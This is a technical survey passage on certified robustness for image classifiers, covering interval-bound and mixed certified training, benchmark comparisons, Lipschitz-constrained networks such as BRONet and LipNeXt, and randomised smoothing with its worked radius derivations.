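Interval training also leaves fewer unstable units, so a verifier has fewer cases to check. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) estimated the share of unstable units by feeding networks noisy copies of handwritten digits. An interval-trained network had about a third as many as one trained with a strong form of adversarial training. But interval training lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way for a radius of 2/255 reached 67.49%, while the same architecture reached 91.27% with ordinary training.

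### Mixing intervals with attacks

Newer methods combine interval bounds with adversarial examples to recover some of the lost accuracy. SABR attacks the image, then propagates intervals from a small box around the point the attack found. The size of the box is a fixed fraction λ of the full radius, and SABR shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the perturbation set. With λ = 1 the box is the whole set, and as λ approaches 0 the method becomes adversarial training.

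TAPS divides the network instead of the input region. It propagates intervals through the earlier layers to get a box of possible intermediate values, then attacks the later layers by searching for the worst point in that box. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.

MTL-IBP computes both losses on the full perturbation set and takes a weighted average:

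(1 − α) · (loss at the adversarial example) + α · (interval upper bound).

The best weight depends strongly on the radius. For CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. The corresponding values of λ for SABR were 0.01 and 0.7, so at 2/255 its boxes had only 1% of the radius that the verifier later had to cover.

None of these mixed losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case. The certificates are still sound because a separate verifier computes them after training and covers the full perturbation set. But if the weight on the intervals is too small, the verifier can no longer find proofs. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) reduced the weight step by step on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified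 accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

### Why loose bounds often train better networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared five relaxations on four image datasets and found that training with the tighter ones generally gave worse results, even though their bounds are closer to the true worst-case loss. No tight relaxation consistently beat interval bounds. The proposed explanation is that training follows the gradient in small steps, so the loss has to respond predictably to small changes in the weights, and tighter relaxations can make it less predictable.

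One requirement is that the bounds change continuously as the weights change. Under CROWN's original rule, an unstable unit's lower line switches from slope 0 to slope 1 once the upper limit is further from zero than the lower limit. For a unit with limits −1 and 1, the slope is 0. If a training step moves the upper limit to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and the line's value at −1 drops from 0 to −1. This can make the loss jump, and the gradient before the step does not reflect the jump. Interval bounds avoid this problem because they use only sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs, all of which are continuous.

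The other requirement is low sensitivity, meaning that a small change in the weights should not change the loss in a complicated way. In linear relaxations, the upper line of an unstable unit has slope u/(u − l), and the calculation multiplies these slopes across layers. A step that looks helpful at the current weights may therefore increase the loss.

The evidence for both explanations comes mostly from comparing methods. Jovanović and colleagues found that interval bounds had a continuous loss and low sensitivity, and that relaxations without these properties did worse. The relaxations also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much each property matters. Researchers have since tried to smooth the loss to make tight relaxations easier to train with, but Mao and colleagues report that interval bounds remained the most effective.

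Tighter intervals from interval training can't explain the best results at small radii. Mao and colleagues found that, at those radii, the networks with higher certified accuracy had looser intervals, and the best had a tightness close to zero. Those networks depend on branch and bound to finish the proof.

### CTBench and the effect of fair tuning

Mao and colleagues built CTBench because papers on certified training often compared a new, carefully tuned method with older results for competing methods. They put the main methods into one code library and used each to train the same seven-layer convolutional network. They tuned the settings systematically and checked all the networks with the same branch-and-bound verifier. They also fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over a group of images.

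Most methods did better in CTBench than in earlier published results, and the older ones often improved most. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, the share of images without a correct certified prediction fell from 6.90% to 6.20% for interval training and from 6.38% to 6.05% for the best newer method. The table gives the results for colour images, with clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy in each cell, in per cent.

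| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7 / 72.4 / ≈0 | 78.7 / 35.9 / ≈0 | 46.8 / 33.2 / ≈0 |
| Interval bounds | 67.5 / 56.1 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.3 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.8 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.3 / 22.1 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 65.6 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 36.1 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.2 / 21.0 |
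| TAPS | 74.4 / 62.6 / 61.3 | 50.0 / 35.7 / 35.3 | 28.6 / 21.7 / 21.6 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 67.7 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 36.0 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 28.5 / 27.7 |

An entry of "≈0" means the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few for a reliable estimate. De Palma's larger test on TinyImageNet certified 17.4% of 500 images for an adversarially trained network, so some images can be certified for such networks at that radius.

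Mixing attacks into training raises certified accuracy substantially at small radii, where MTL-IBP leads interval training by more than eight points on CIFAR-10 and almost eight on TinyImageNet. At 8/255 its lead is 0.13 points, although its clean accuracy is almost six points higher. CROWN-IBP, which computes interval bounds inside the network and a tighter linear bound on its output, is a partial exception to the paradox. It did better than interval training at the two smaller radii and worse at the largest.

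### What changed in 2026

Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as a "teacher" for the "student" network to be certified. De Palma trained the student to match the teacher's values in the layer before the output, in addition to minimizing a loss that mixes attacks and intervals. On TinyImageNet this raised average certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61% and clean accuracy from 41.31% to 43.86%.

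Melis and colleagues used the teacher's output probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image, student on the attacked image) + α · (interval upper bound),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes, so it always pushes for more. The teacher sets a finite target. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and a rival 0.1, the student's target margin between them is log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

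AD-CERT reached certified accuracies of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 28.19% on TinyImageNet, gains of 0.4 to 0.7 points over MTL-IBP in CTBench. A training method can make a network harder to attack and also harder to certify. When Melis and colleagues ran De Palma's method with their own teacher and settings at 2/255, it had higher accuracy under attack than AD-CERT (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%).

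Better tuning of an older method brought a larger gain. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran an automated search over 300 configurations for each method and benchmark. They compared methods by their best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy instead of by a single configuration. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP reached 30.67% certified accuracy, more than two points above AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, every method they tested, including plain interval training, reached about 35% certified accuracy, and they conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

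Published figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using held-out training images. The trade-offs were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. The certificates for the test images are still valid, but a smaller share of new images would probably be both correctly classified and certified.

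### Fragile or merely unproved

In Bunzel's comparison, the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 75.28%, 39.4 points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy. Very little of this gap comes from failed proofs on the AD-CERT network. Of every 100 test images, the network misclassifies about 46 before anyone alters them, and attacks succeed on another 17. The verifier certifies 36, which leaves less than one image undecided.

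The AD-CERT network's teacher has the same architecture but keeps 41.99% accuracy under attack, 5.3 points more than the student, and classifies 73.55% of clean images correctly, compared with the student's 53.69%. Certified training therefore made proofs possible but reduced robustness somewhat and clean accuracy a lot. The remaining 33 points of the gap are between this small teacher and Bunzel's leading model. Neither has useful certificates at this radius, so their difference presumably comes from network size, data and amount of training.

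Those 33 points reflect fragility only in the sense that the networks we can certify are weaker. The leading model may be robust on about three quarters of the images, but no verifier can currently confirm it. Most of the gap would be due to missing proofs if a verifier could, and more of it would be fragility if stronger attacks broke the model. Missing proofs are easier to see at 2/255, even in networks trained for certification. MTL-IBP in CTBench has 67.7% accuracy under attack and 64.4% certified accuracy, so about three images in 100 are undecided.

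More precise verification of today's certified networks would thus add little at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. SortNet has the best certified accuracy here, 40.39%, in the comparisons by De Palma and by Melis and colleagues. Its architecture has a built-in limit on how much its outputs can change. At 2/255, however, SortNet reaches only 56.94%, about eight points below AD-CERT.

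## Networks built with a fixed limit on sensitivity

SortNet's built-in limit is a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If the designer fixes this constant before training, a single run of the network gives both a prediction and a certificate, so no verifier has to search for a proof. Most such networks limit changes in ℓ2 distance, and the largest now have two billion parameters.

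### From a margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores for an input x, and suppose that F has Lipschitz constant L. Then

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

for every input x and every change δ, where both sides use ℓ2 length. Let u be the change in the scores. The winning class's lead over a rival changes by the winner's entry in u minus the rival's entry. This is the dot product of u with a list that has 1 for the winner, −1 for the rival and 0 everywhere else. That list has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore stays the same within a radius of

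margin / (L√2).

In the worst case, the winner's score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.354. The standard test radius for these networks is 36/255, or 0.141, which is two and a half times smaller. Certifying at 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2, and certifying at radius 1 requires a margin of 1.41. For an ℓ∞ attacker, with L also defined in ℓ∞, each score can move by the full L‖δ‖, so the factor √2 becomes 2.

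As with a linear classifier, a large margin doesn't ensure robustness unless L is limited. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network, meaning one with L at most 1, had a margin of only 0.34, which gave it a certified radius of about 0.24.

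### Why every layer should be orthogonal

A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector. A ReLU's constant is 1. A composition's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the constants of its functions, so multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on the network's constant, L. Computing L exactly is NP-hard.

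For an ordinary network, this product of layer constants is too large to be useful. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, and ten such pairs give a bound of more than a million. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, describe a network of 110 linear layers whose true constant is about 235 and whose product is about 10^10. With that product, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of less than a billionth.

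Dividing each layer by its own constant brings the bound down to 1 but can also shrink the output. In the two-number example, each layer now leaves one number unchanged and divides the other by four. Each pair of layers shrinks its input fourfold, so after ten pairs the output is about a millionth of the original size and hardly any margin is left, although the bound is valid.

Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, and it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 for the linear layers is exact at any depth.

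### Three ways to impose the limit

The oldest approach adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, where W is a layer's weight matrix. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty replaces each singular value σ of W (the factors by which W stretches its main directions) with σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. But there is only time for a few such steps between weight updates, and the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away from orthogonality, so the layers end up only nearly orthogonal. The errors multiply across layers, so if each of 100 layers stretches its input by 1%, the whole network could stretch it by a factor of 2.7.

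The second approach is parameterisation. The trainer adjusts a free matrix θ, and the network uses W = Φ(θ), where the function Φ returns an orthogonal matrix for every θ. One such function is

Φ(θ) = exp(A), with A = θ − θᵀ and exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The matrix A is skew-symmetric, meaning its transpose is −A. The transpose of exp(A) is therefore exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. For example, let θ have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Then A has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and exp(A) has the rows (0.540, −0.841) and (0.841, 0.540), which is a rotation by one radian. Ordinary gradient descent can change θ freely, and W will still be a rotation.

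In practice a program has to cut the series short. If it stops after A²/2 in this example, the resulting matrix stretches every vector by 12%. BRONet, the model that Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, uses a formula that needs no series:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same. A single layer of this type cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but in tests, deep stacks of these layers did about as well as or better than stacks of other orthogonal layers.

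Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal. A convolution applies one small filter at every position of an image, and making that filter orthogonal does not make the whole operation orthogonal. BRONet uses a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, then makes each of those matrices orthogonal.

The third approach changes the optimiser instead of the network. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step would move W off it. The optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface, converts the remainder into a small skew-symmetric matrix A, and replaces W with W·exp(A). Both factors are orthogonal, so the new W is too. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has found a way to do this directly for convolution filters.

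### Activations that keep the length of a change

A ReLU erases any change to a number that stays negative. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proposed an alternative called GroupSort, which divides a layer's numbers into small groups and sorts each group. The output contains the same numbers in a different order, so a small change to the input produces a change of the same size in the output. With groups of two, GroupSort turns (−2, 5) into (5, −2), while a ReLU returns (0, 5).

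The absolute value shows why this matters. Suppose a network first turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which has length |x|. Sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns |x|. If the pair goes through ReLUs instead, at least one entry is always zero, and a final layer with both weights equal to 1/√2 returns only |x|/2. This halves the slope and the certified radius.

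Residual layers, which add their input to their output, can make up for this loss. One such layer computes

x − τWᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b),

and is 1-Lipschitz as long as τ is at most 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. With a single input, W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, it returns x + 2·ReLU(−x), which is exactly |x|.

### Which functions these networks can represent

For a problem with two classes, the limit on sensitivity doesn't rule out any decision boundary. Let the score be an input's distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input changes this score by at most the distance moved, so the score is 1-Lipschitz. The certified radius then equals the true distance to the boundary.

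Networks can come arbitrarily close to such scores. The 2018 work on GroupSort proved that networks with suitably limited weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, although the proof uses ℓ∞ distance. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proved a similar result in ℓ2 for ReLU networks built from the residual layers above. Both results cover inputs from a bounded region. The question is still open for classifiers with many classes, which have many outputs. The theorems also don't guarantee that the network is a practical size or that training will find it.

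### Training for larger margins

A 1-Lipschitz network may have margins close to zero, which makes its certificates valid but useless. One remedy is to subtract √2·ε from the correct class's score before computing the training loss, where ε is the target radius. The correct class then has the highest score in the loss only if it leads by the margin the certificate needs. Another method, GloRo, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·ε. The winning class scores higher than this extra class only if the input has a certificate at radius ε.

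The margins cannot all grow at once, because the certified regions around images that the network labels differently cannot overlap. If two such images are a distance of 1 apart, their radii add up to at most 1. Lai and colleagues give a statistical version of this limit, in which a small Lipschitz constant restricts how closely a network can fit a large set of examples, so the average margin loss cannot fall below a certain value. They therefore multiply the loss by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class after an offset like the one above. Images with large margins then count for less, and the network can improve the margins of the others. On CIFAR-100, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284.

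Adding training data has helped more. Lai and colleagues added four million images generated by a diffusion model to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 70.6% to 78.3%. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about five percentage points. The generated images amount to more than six doublings but added less than eight points, so they seem to help much less than real images, though the two figures come from different experiments.

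### LipNeXt

Until 2026 these networks were small, and making them larger soon stopped helping. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), published in January, describes a design that scales to billions of parameters. It trains matrices on the manifold of orthogonal matrices and uses no convolutions.

Large networks train with small steps, so the optimiser can use a short approximation. When the update matrix A has a Frobenius norm below 0.05, it computes only I + A + A²/2, and it adds further terms for larger updates. For a two-by-two matrix at the 0.05 limit, the error in length is about two parts in ten million, compared with 12% for the one-radian rotation. The errors still accumulate, so after each pass through the training data the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

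LipNeXt shifts parts of the image instead of using convolutions. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter applied to a single channel preserves length only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, and such a filter only shifts the image. A filter with two entries, a and b, shows why. An image with one bright pixel keeps its length only if a² + b² = 1, and an image with two equal bright pixels side by side keeps its length only if a² + (a + b)² + b² = 2. Together these give ab = 0, so one entry must be zero.

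Each block of the network computes

σ(M·Rᵀ·S(R(X + p)) + b),

where X holds the image's features and p is a learned signal that marks each position. The orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels, and S then moves a sixteenth of them one step in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. Rᵀ undoes the mixing, a second orthogonal matrix M transforms the result, and b is a constant. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel cut it to 79.0%, possibly because the network then lost track of where things were.

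These operations also work with 16-bit numbers, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision. On eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million.

For the scaling experiments, Hu and colleagues used 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. They kept the depth at 32 layers and doubled the width twice, from 1,024 channels to 2,048 and then 4,096. Each doubling roughly quadrupled the number of parameters. Certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 26.2% and then 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy was 26.9% with 64 layers and 26.8% with 128. Among networks with a billion parameters, the one with 32 layers did best.

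The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy on all of ImageNet, in per cent. LiResNet is an earlier design from the same research group, and LiResNet++ is its improved version.

| Model | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
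| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At 36/255, the larger LipNeXt certifies 3.6 points more than BRONet when neither uses generated images. It leads BRONet with generated images by only half a point. It has about 23 times as many parameters as that BRONet, and its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. LipNeXt's 8.2-point gain at radius 1 is over a LiResNet about one fortieth its size. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii, so no single network achieves both results.

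On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters and generated training data reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 87.2% and 78.3% for BRONet. Without generated data, larger networks began to overfit. Going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2% but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. AOL, a 2022 network, still has higher certified accuracy at 108/255 (49.0%), but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

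The certified changes are very small for a full-sized photograph. Changing every number in an ImageNet picture by just 1/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.52, which is beyond even the radius of 1. The certificates also assume exact arithmetic, and Murray (2026) showed in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding in the deployed network can invalidate them.

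The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues covers no later image classifier of this kind. In the same month, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still ranked Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as state of the art against ℓ2 attackers. Randomised smoothing can also be seen as a way to impose a Lipschitz constant.

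### Why attention has no finite constant

LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers but leaves out attention, their central component. Attention works on tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a piece of the input, such as an image patch. In a simplified form without weight matrices, attention computes the output for token i as an average of all the tokens xⱼ, each weighted in proportion to exp(xᵢ·xⱼ).

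Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that no finite constant limits the sensitivity of self-attention, whichever ℓp distance is used to measure it. Suppose the tokens are the single numbers x, 10 and −10. If x = 0, all three weights are equal and the output for x is 0. If x moves to 0.1, the weights for 10 and −10 become proportional to e and 1/e, and the output rises to about 5.8. Near x = 0, the output changes 67 times as fast as x. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, it changes 6,667 times as fast. This ratio has no upper limit because the tokens can be arbitrarily far apart.

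Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) showed that for n tokens this constant grows no faster than √n, and that this rate is tight for realistic sequence lengths. But the range of inputs to each later layer depends on the weights of the layers before it, and the constants multiply across layers.

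Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in attention with a squared distance, so that a token gives little weight to tokens whose vectors are far from its own. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant if the same weight matrix transforms both tokens before the comparison. Their upper bound on that constant still grows with the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens, one attention head of 64 dimensions and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound is about 74 for one layer and more than 5,000 for two. Language models handle many thousands of tokens, and Delattre and Cao call such bounds vacuous at those lengths.

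Kim and colleagues also tried dividing each attention layer by its bound, in a model that predicts text one character at a time. With eight layers, the test loss was 1.079, compared with 1.017 for standard attention. Increasing the constrained model to 16 layers made up most of the difference, lowering its loss to 1.029. Standard attention failed to train at that depth under the same fixed learning rate.

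*LipsFormer* (2023) replaced the transformer's components with Lipschitz versions and reached 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet with 24 million parameters, compared with 57.0% for LipNeXt. However, the design was meant to stabilize training, and the network's Lipschitz constant is too large for useful certificates. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

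A newer design moves each token a small step away from the attention average:

x − η · (weighted average of Ay over the tokens y),

where A is a weight matrix. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, proved that this is 1-Lipschitz in x if η is at most 2 divided by the largest possible ‖Ay‖². With A = 1 and the tokens 10 and −10, η can be at most 0.02. Near x = 0 the average changes 100 times as fast as x, so the output changes at a rate of 1 − 0.02 · 100 = −1, which is just within the limit. Furuya and colleagues also proved that such transformers can approximate any function with a single output that obeys the same limits.

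But this constant of 1 assumes that the other tokens stay fixed, and an attacker who alters a whole image changes all of them. The layer also has a finite constant for changes in the other tokens, but it can be larger than 1. Furuya and colleagues add that the permitted step size depends on the range of each layer's inputs, which is hard to estimate.

Random noise can provide a certificate without a bound on the sensitivity of attention, if the noise is added early enough. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) tested noise at different points in an image transformer. Noise added after an attention block gave no certificate, because the network learned to cancel it during training. Noise added just after the step that turns image patches into tokens, before any attention, worked as the theory predicts.

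## Certifying a majority vote over noisy copies of the input

Randomised smoothing can certify a network of any architecture, including one with attention, because the proof treats the network as a black box. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Moving the input a short distance only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so an attacker can shift only a limited share of the votes. This was the first method to produce certificates for full-sized ImageNet photographs.

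### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any classifier, known here as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest,

where ε adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input. The certificate covers g only. The base classifier on its own may be as easy to attack as ever.

A σ of 0.5 is half the distance from black to white, and few networks can classify images this noisy unless they have trained on them. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared base classifiers trained on clean and noisy ImageNet images at this noise level. Standard smoothing had a certified accuracy, counting certificates of any size, of 0.4% with the classifier trained on clean images and 56.5% with the one trained on noisy images.

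### Deriving the radius from the worst case

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the largest radius the vote can justify. Suppose f returns class A on a share p of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker moves x by δ. The defender knows nothing else about f, so the proof has to consider every classifier that returns A on a share p of the noisy copies of x, and find the one that returns A on the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ.

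At any point z, the probability density of the noise around x + δ, divided by the density around x, is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

The worst classifier assigns A to the points where this ratio is lowest, until those points hold a share p of the copies of x, and assigns a rival class to all other points. Swapping some of A's points for others with the same total probability around x would bring in points with a higher ratio and so raise A's share around x + δ. This is the reasoning behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing. The ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, so the worst classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ.

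Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. Along any one direction the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so a flat boundary that leaves A a share p lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack brings the input closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, and A's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half, and A keeps its majority, as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

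R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. An attack of length 1 could cut A's share from 99% to 63%, and one of length 1.16 could cut it to 50%.

This is the largest radius that p alone can guarantee, because the linear classifier in the proof is a counterexample at any greater distance. If the base classifier is linear, the radius equals the distance to the boundary. That distance was 4 for the linear classifier worked by hand earlier. With σ = 2, that classifier gives the same answer on Φ(2), or 97.7%, of the noisy copies, so the formula gives a radius of 2 × 2 = 4.

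The formula assumes that one rival gets all the remaining votes. If the defender also knows that no rival gets more than a share q, the radius becomes

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With p = 0.45, q = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this gives a certified radius of 0.29, although A has no majority. But the defender must then bound the shares of all the classes at once, and the usual correction divides the permitted error among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a less wasteful procedure that typically needs to correct for only three to five classes.

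### Smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint

A second proof uses the margin rule for Lipschitz networks. Let p(x) be class A's share of the vote at x. The function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for every base classifier, and it equals zero when p(x) is one half. Dividing its value by its Lipschitz constant gives σΦ⁻¹(p(x)), the same radius as before.

The share p(x) also has a finite Lipschitz constant, but using it directly certifies a much smaller radius than using Φ⁻¹. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) bounds this constant by √(2/π), or about 0.8, for σ = 1. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the margin rule then certifies a radius of only 0.31, about a quarter of the 1.16 obtained with Φ⁻¹. Near-unanimous shares are much harder to change than shares near one half, and Φ⁻¹ accounts for this.

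Noise therefore gives a transformer a known limit on sensitivity, which its attention layers lack. But while a defender can compute the margin of a network built from 1-Lipschitz layers in a single run, they can only estimate the share p(x), because it is an average over infinitely many noisy copies.

### Estimating the vote

Cohen and colleagues' certification algorithm first runs f on 100 noisy copies and takes the most common class as its candidate. It then runs f on 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first 100 votes would bias the count, because the candidate won that sample partly by luck. The algorithm uses the count to compute a lower confidence bound on p. This bound is the value of p at which a count this high or higher would occur with probability α = 0.001. The algorithm returns the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound) if the bound is above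 one half, and abstains otherwise.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes agree. The bound is about 0.989, so the radius is just under 1.15 instead of the 1.16 that the observed 99% share would give. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to about 1.

Large radii need far more samples. If the true share is p, the chance that all n votes agree is pⁿ, so after a unanimous vote the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. The algorithm cannot certify a larger radius with that many votes, even for a base classifier that returns the same class everywhere and so cannot be attacked. Reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and reaching 5σ about 24 million.

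A smoothing certificate is therefore statistical, unlike a verifier's proof. Each time the algorithm runs, it has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. This chance comes from the noise, not the choice of image, so the 0.1% limit holds for every input, including one an attacker has prepared, provided the attacker cannot predict the noise.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes fewer samples. The defender counts the votes for the top two classes and abstains if chance could explain the difference. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can raise the abstention rate without leaving the certified radius by moving the input to a point where the vote is nearly even.

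Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours.

### Removing the noise before classifying

The proof allows any base classifier, including one that first removes noise from the image. Denoised smoothing (2020) places a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, which then needs no training on noisy images. The early denoisers were weak, and the method certified 33% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

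Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to recover clean images from noisy ones. During its training, a diffusion model sees images of the form

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · (standard Gaussian noise),

where α_t falls as the step number t rises. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image. To match the two, the defender finds the step at which

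σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t,

multiplies the noisy image by √α_t and passes it to the diffusion model. With σ = 1, on the scale from −1 to 1 that these models use, α_t is one half. The classifier labels the cleaned image, and the defender repeats the process for every vote.

A diffusion model normally generates an image over hundreds of small steps, but for smoothing, a single step is faster and more accurate. The first step already has all the available information about the original image. Each later step adds a little new noise, which leads the model to generate details that may belong to another class. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also notes that errors accumulate over many steps.

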